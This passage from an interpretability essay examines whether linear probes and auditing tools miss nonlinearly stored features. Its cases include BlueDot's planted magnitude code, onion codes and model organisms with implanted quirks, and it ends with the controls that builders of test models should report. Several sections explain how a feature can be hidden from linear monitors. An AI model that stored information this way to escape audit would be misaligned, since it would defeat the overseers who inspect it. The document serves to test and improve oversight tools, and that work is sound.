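Gupta and colleagues report a case that is closer to a magnitude code. They gave Llama sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of confidence, and read the activation at the full stop. Under uncertainty, the activation stayed near the spoke for one of the two days and moved inwards, rather than into the arc between them. An even split between the days reduced the average radius by 21% to 27%.

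This is ordinary linear storage if the feature is the day, since a weaker "Monday" is a shorter vector in the same direction. If the feature is instead certainty, the distance from the centre encodes it, whichever day the sentence favours. If all seven days were equally common, no weighted sum of the two ring coordinates would recover certainty, just as none recovers sentiment from the planted ring.

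That applies only to the plane of the ring. The sentences differ in words such as "always" and "sometimes", so a linear probe on the full activation could probably tell the confidence levels apart. Gupta and colleagues did not report such a probe, nor did they test whether changing the radius changes the model's stated confidence. The radius would count as a hidden code for certainty only if the probe failed and the stated confidence changed with the radius.

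## What a result on a planted model shows about ordinary models

A tool that misses the country feature in BlueDot's network has missed one encoding in one layer of a small classifier. Whether this matters to people who use the tool on ordinary models depends on how closely that encoding resembles the ones networks learn unaided.

### The encodings side by side

The table compares BlueDot's magnitude code with four arrangements that networks learned from their task alone.

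| Encoding | Does a linear probe fail? | Does a small nonlinear probe succeed? | What produced it? | Does it persist when dimensions are plentiful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted magnitude code (country in BlueDot's network) | Yes, AUC 0.49 | Yes, AUC 0.99 | Undocumented, probably deliberate | Yes, with 64 dimensions for eight features |
| Antipodal pair | No, AUC 0.98 for features active 5% of the time | Yes | Too few dimensions, and features that rarely occur together | No |
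| Onion code | Yes, recovers 1% of sequences | No, recovers 4% | A narrow hidden state, and feedback that lets the network peel off each token | No, linear subspaces replace it in wider networks |
| Circle of weekdays | No | Yes, though a linear probe is enough | How often words occur near each other | Yes, in large language models |
| Answer to modular division, with a nonlinear output head | Mostly, 20% accuracy | Yes, the head itself reaches 95% | A readout that does not have to be linear (in some runs only) | Unknown |

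None of the four matches the planted code in every column. A linear probe can read antipodal pairs and circles. It fails on the onion code, but so does a small nonlinear probe, so a tool that reads country from BlueDot's network could still miss the onion code. The transformer with the nonlinear head gives the probe scores most similar to the planted code's. But its head may do part of the division, in which case the linear probe failed because there was no stored answer to find.

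The planted code is also unusual because its layer has dimensions to spare. Antipodal pairs and onion codes disappear when the network has enough dimensions. The weekday circle persists in large models, but linear probes can read it. No unaided network with spare dimensions is yet known to have encoded a finished feature in a way linear probes can't read.

### The dispute over realism

Csordás and colleagues trained networks that learned the onion code from the task alone, and the first two linear methods they tried failed to find it. They argue that interpretability research is converging on methods that can find only linear features, and that certifying a model as safe requires analysing it without that bias. If an auditor's tools can return only directions, even a long list of directions is not evidence that the model contains nothing else. *One axis and two features* makes the similar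 point that a monitor checking only linear directions may report a feature as absent when the layer holds it in another form.

One can accept all this and still expect nonlinear encodings to be rare. An open-minded audit needs a test that could find such an encoding, even if the auditor doesn't expect to find one. The onion code also supports tests like BlueDot's only indirectly, because it defeats different probes than BlueDot's encoding does.

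Sceptics can add that every network that learned a nonlinear encoding unaided needed an unusual setup. The GRUs had a narrow hidden state, received their own output as input and read their memory back in a fixed order. The transformer that learned division had an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. Csordás and colleagues say it is unclear whether onion codes are useful to models trained on more complex tasks.

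These conditions may be less unusual than they sound. Each MLP in an ordinary transformer can act as a nonlinear readout of what earlier layers wrote. Limited width also does not fully explain the onion code, because GRUs of the same width found a linear solution when they received no feedback. Csordás and colleagues point out that their network was small but its task was also very simple, so a very large network with a very complex task might also find nonlinear solutions. That argument is weaker, because a harder task does not by itself create a fixed reading order.

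*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) probes networks that predict the properties of molecules. In a version of the MACE network trained on small molecules, a linear probe for geometric information had an R² of only 0.100, the lowest of the networks compared. A small neural network used as the probe reached 0.439, which moved MACE up to fourth place. The paper attributes the gap to MACE's architecture, which repeatedly multiplies parts of its activations together. If that is right, some ordinary networks may store information nonlinearly because of how their layers compute, even when they have no shortage of dimensions.

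This is probably the best evidence that the problem extends beyond toy networks, but the result is much weaker than BlueDot's. The linear probe recovered some information, and the nonlinear probe recovered less than half of the variance. As with the Othello network, it would also help to run the same probes on a copy with random weights. Even if the whole gap between the probes is real, most language models do not multiply their activations the way MACE does.

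Testing a tool on a planted encoding can be worthwhile even if such encodings are rare. Someone who relies on the tool to find a dangerous feature wants to know when it fails, and an atypical case can show that. Training that penalises a readout can also produce these encodings, so their rate in ordinary models may not apply to models trained that way.

It is unsurprising that some planted encoding defeats a tool, because a builder can always plant a harder one. Suppose a layer spreads a yes-or-no answer over k neurons, each of which is 0 or 1 at random, and the answer is "yes" when their sum is odd. Any k − 1 of the neurons reveal nothing about the answer, and a probe that computes a polynomial of degree below k has the same average score for "yes" and "no". With three neurons, this is true of every quadratic probe. Yet a later layer can compute the answer with about k ReLU neurons. A builder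 can therefore defeat any fixed polynomial probe by choosing a large enough k.

Worst-case testing needs a limit on what the builder may plant. One reasonable limit is the number of neurons the network needs to write and read the code. BlueDot's code needs few, since in the idealised four-level version two extra neurons can write it and two can read it. Users learn much more about a tool when it misses an encoding that needs so few neurons than when it misses one that takes hundreds of neurons to decode and has no known origin outside the test.

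### What follows from a failure or a pass

A tool fails only if it misses information that the network uses. In BlueDot's network, moving activations within one plane changed the answer on country and almost nothing else, so a tool that finds no country feature there has missed information that affects the network's answer. In the sphere network whose later layers barely use the sphere, a tool that ignored the sphere would have missed very little of what the network does.

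A genuine failure on a planted model proves that the tool can miss a certain kind of encoding. It does not show how often this matters in ordinary models, because the builder chose both the encoding and how many features would have it. For example, one feature in eight has an unusual encoding in BlueDot's network because BlueDot built a puzzle with one odd feature.

A quadratic probe can succeed on quite different encodings, so its success on a planted model doesn't show which encoding the model uses. It reads country well from BlueDot's layer, and also from a network with a quite different encoding that the prize-winning entrant trained for the puzzle's last task. In that network, three other features determine which of eight neurons encodes country, so no single neuron or direction always carries it. *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission* reports that a linear probe on that layer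 is only 64% accurate, while a quadratic probe is about 99% accurate.

A quadratic probe cannot reliably read the inner layers of a long onion code, so these two results do not show that quadratic probes can handle nonlinear encodings in general. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that evidence that a network stores one feature linearly is not enough to show that it stores another the same way. A tool's success on one nonlinear geometry is likewise little evidence that it will work on another.

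The entrants' success is also weaker evidence because they had labels. Anyone with labels for country can fit two probes and see the gap between them within minutes. An auditor usually has no label for the feature that matters most, and may not have thought of that feature. The success of a method that needs labels is therefore little evidence of whether methods that must find features on their own, such as sparse autoencoders, would succeed.

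### How the base rate changes a tool's value

Suppose that a tool finds 95% of linear features and 10% of magnitude-coded ones, and that a share m of a model's features is magnitude-coded. The share of features it finds overall is

0.95·(1 − m) + 0.10·m = 0.95 − 0.85·m.

These detection rates are invented for illustration. The table gives the result for three values of m:

| Magnitude-coded features (m) | Features the tool finds | Share of the missed features that are magnitude-coded |
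|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 15% |
| 7% | 89% | 58% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 95% |

The 7% comes from Nadaf, whose figure measures something else, and serves here only as a plausible round value.

If 1% of features are magnitude-coded, missing them barely affects the tool's total. Most of the features it misses are linear, because linear features are so much more common, and improving its performance on those would help most. Magnitude-coded features make up most of what it misses if their share is 7%.

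The difference can decide which tool to use. A more flexible tool that finds 90% of features of either kind would beat the original tool if 0.95 − 0.85·m is less than 0.90, which happens when m is above about 5.9%. The original tool is better when m is 1%, and the flexible one is slightly better when m is 7%. Existing measurements are too rough to tell these two rates apart.

The same formula shows why a single average score on a planted model can mislead. If one feature in eight is magnitude-coded, as in BlueDot's network, the original tool finds 84% of features on average. That average depends mostly on how many unusual features the builder included. A benchmark should report the detection rate for each kind of encoding separately, so readers can combine the rates with their own estimate of m.

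The overall rate may also be the wrong number for a safety audit. An auditor looking for one dangerous concept in a model has a 95% chance of finding it if it is stored linearly and a 10% chance if it has a magnitude code. The value of m is a good guide to which case applies only if the concept is like the model's other features. If the training that produced the concept also affected its encoding, m could be tiny for the model as a whole and still be a poor guide to how that concept is stored.

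### A benchmark with only linear features

Researchers have begun to study the realism of test models directly. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, plants only linear features, the opposite of BlueDot's approach. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Each synthetic activation comes from a formula instead of a network. The formula multiplies the direction of each active feature by the feature's strength and adds up the results.

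The benchmark copies several properties of real data. A few features are common, most are rare, and some tend to occur together. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also matched the typical length of the activations to that of a layer in Pythia-160m, a small language model.

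The researchers then checked whether autoencoders behave on this data as they do on language models, and found that five known patterns reappear. For example, the design that best recovers individual features is again poor at reconstructing activations, and autoencoder outputs again work poorly for probing. Few builders of planted models have compared their models with real ones in this much detail.

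Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a "controlled lower-bound test". An autoencoder that fails when every feature is linear by construction is unlikely to succeed on a real language model, where some features may be nonlinear. But passing the benchmark doesn't show that it would succeed there. In the detection-rate example, the benchmark could help estimate the 95% for linear features, but not the 10% or m.

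One SynthSAEBench result does bear on onion codes. *From Flat to Hierarchical* used an autoencoder that picks directions one at a time, and took its better reconstructions as indirect evidence of features that ordinary autoencoders miss. Autoencoders of this type also reconstruct activations better on SynthSAEBench, but they do so by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the planted features. The benchmark's data contains no magnitude codes, so better reconstruction does not show that one is present.

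Reproducing five known patterns doesn't show that all the features of real models are linear, because a benchmark with a few percent of magnitude codes might reproduce them too. To test this, one could replace 1%, 7% and then 50% of the planted features with magnitude codes and rerun the comparisons. If the patterns changed at some rate, the presence of the original patterns in language models would be evidence against rates that high. If they never changed, they wouldn't support the benchmark's assumption of linearity.

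### Lessons from implanted behaviours

Two other studies from 2026 examine model organisms, which are language models that researchers train to show an unwanted or odd behaviour so they can test whether a tool detects it. Both studies concern implanted behaviours, so they apply to the geometry of encodings only by analogy, but they address the same problem of judging a tool by models built to test it.

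In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models using seven methods. Each model had one of three harmless quirks: stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tested four tools for looking inside the models.

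The scores depended strongly on how the researchers had implanted the quirk, and the ranking of the methods changed from one quirk to another. One of the methods was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41% of the time on average in the trained models, but only 16% of the time in models that had learned the quirk by imitating a trained model's outputs. Mixing unrelated text into the training data lowered the oracle's score in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

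Szablewski and colleagues also tried a more realistic method, adding examples of the quirk to one stage of a model's original training instead of training the finished model further. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to read, both with oracles and with activation steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to the activations and looks for changes in the output. Szablewski and colleagues advise developers to test each tool on models built in many ways and not to treat the result for any single model as meaningful on its own.

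If this carries over to geometry, two networks with the same planted code could differ in how easy they are to read. The puzzle entries suggest this. The final sphere network and BlueDot's network both encode country in a distance, but a linear probe scores about 0.6 on the sphere network and 0.49 on BlueDot's. A result on BlueDot's network therefore covers only one way of constructing a magnitude code. An artificial test can also be too easy as well as too hard, because the planting method may leave traces that an ordinary model would lack.

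In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) proposed that builders measure the traces that implanting a behaviour leaves in a model organism. They run the organism and its base model on 10,000 passages of web text and average the difference between the two models' activations in a middle layer. They then translate this difference into candidate words and count how many relate to the implanted behaviour. If general web text is enough to reveal the behaviour, the organism's activations are not very natural. They also compare the two models' general knowledge, chat quality and style of reasoning.

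Wang and colleagues applied their measures to 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. Some had become much worse at ordinary conversation, which could not be seen from how often they showed the target behaviour. The quirk was easier to find with the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its earlier activations, in models that had stayed closer to the base model. The logit lens's success correlated with the models' scores on a test of general knowledge (0.76) and with their chat quality (0.61).

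A more realistic model organism can be easier to read with one tool and harder to read with another. Szablewski and colleagues found the integrated models harder to read with oracles and steering, whereas Wang and colleagues found the less damaged models easier to read with the logit lens. The two studies define realism differently, and correlations across 19 models don't prove that damage causes the logit lens to fail. Even so, we can't assume we know whether a tool's score on an artificial model is too high or too low, which makes it hard to correct a score on a planted encoding for the encoding's artificiality.

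The naturalness measure does not transfer directly to geometry, because BlueDot's network has no base model and its unusual part is how it stores a feature. But one could compare a planted network with a network trained on the task alone. In BlueDot's layer, 53 of the 64 neurons are off for nearly every sentence. If an ordinary network of the same design has only a few such neurons, the planted layer is unnatural in a way unrelated to distance codes, and a tool might succeed or fail because of that difference.

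### Controls that a builder should report

The most useful control is an unconstrained twin, a second network with the same design, data and length of training, but trained on the task loss alone. The builder should fit the same probes at the same layer of both networks. If a linear probe recovers the feature in the twin but not in the planted network, the builder's intervention produced the encoding. If it fails in both, ordinary training can produce the encoding, which makes the planted network far more relevant to ordinary models. The twin should also match the planted network's accuracy, as Szablewski and colleagues matched the strength of each quirk. Otherwise, a difference in probe results may come from how well the networks learned the task.

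The comparison needs several twins trained from different random seeds, because different seeds can lead to different encodings and a single twin may be unrepresentative. In the division experiment by Saurez and colleagues, some runs formed circles that a linear probe could use and others did not. Even if ten twins all store country linearly, the true rate of nonlinear storage could be as high as 26%, since at that rate all ten would come out linear about 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 twins, all linear. The trained part of BlueDot's network is small enough to make this practical.

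Seeds also affect comparisons between tools. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four similar autoencoders from three starting points each. On several common measures of quality, the best autoencoder was different for each starting point. Szablewski and colleagues found that changing the order of the training data made little difference to their scores, but they checked only one quirk. These findings are compatible because random variation matters most when the differences being measured are small. A gap between AUCs of 0.49 and 0.99 would be very unlikely to disappear with a new seed. But *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature* reports linear-probe AUCs of 0.57 and 0.62 for two successive versions of the sphere network, and one run of each is not enough to show that the second hides country less well.

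The builder should train both the planted network and its twin at several widths, from too narrow for separate directions to much wider than necessary. If Csordás and colleagues had trained only their widest networks, they would have concluded that GRUs store sequences in linear subspaces. If they had trained only the two narrowest, they might have mistaken the onion code for the normal solution. For a planted code, the twins' results matter most. If narrow twins learn the code and wide ones don't, a test on the planted network is relevant to crowded layers. If no twin learns it at any width, a shortage of directions is a poor reason to expect the code in ordinary models.

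A builder who reports only that a linear probe fails has not shown that the layer encodes the feature nonlinearly, because the layer may not hold the feature at all. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, CLIP's text encoder had apparently lost most of the information about spatial relations by its last layer. A linear probe there scored only 0.066 and a small neural network only 0.086, while a linear probe given just a list of the caption's words scored 0.359.

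If a nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the builder should report the probe's size and also run the probe on a network with random weights. If both probes fail and the network still gives the right answers, as the GRUs of width 64 did, decoding the feature may take more steps than either probe can perform. The builder should then add a probe that decodes the activation in the same order as the network does.
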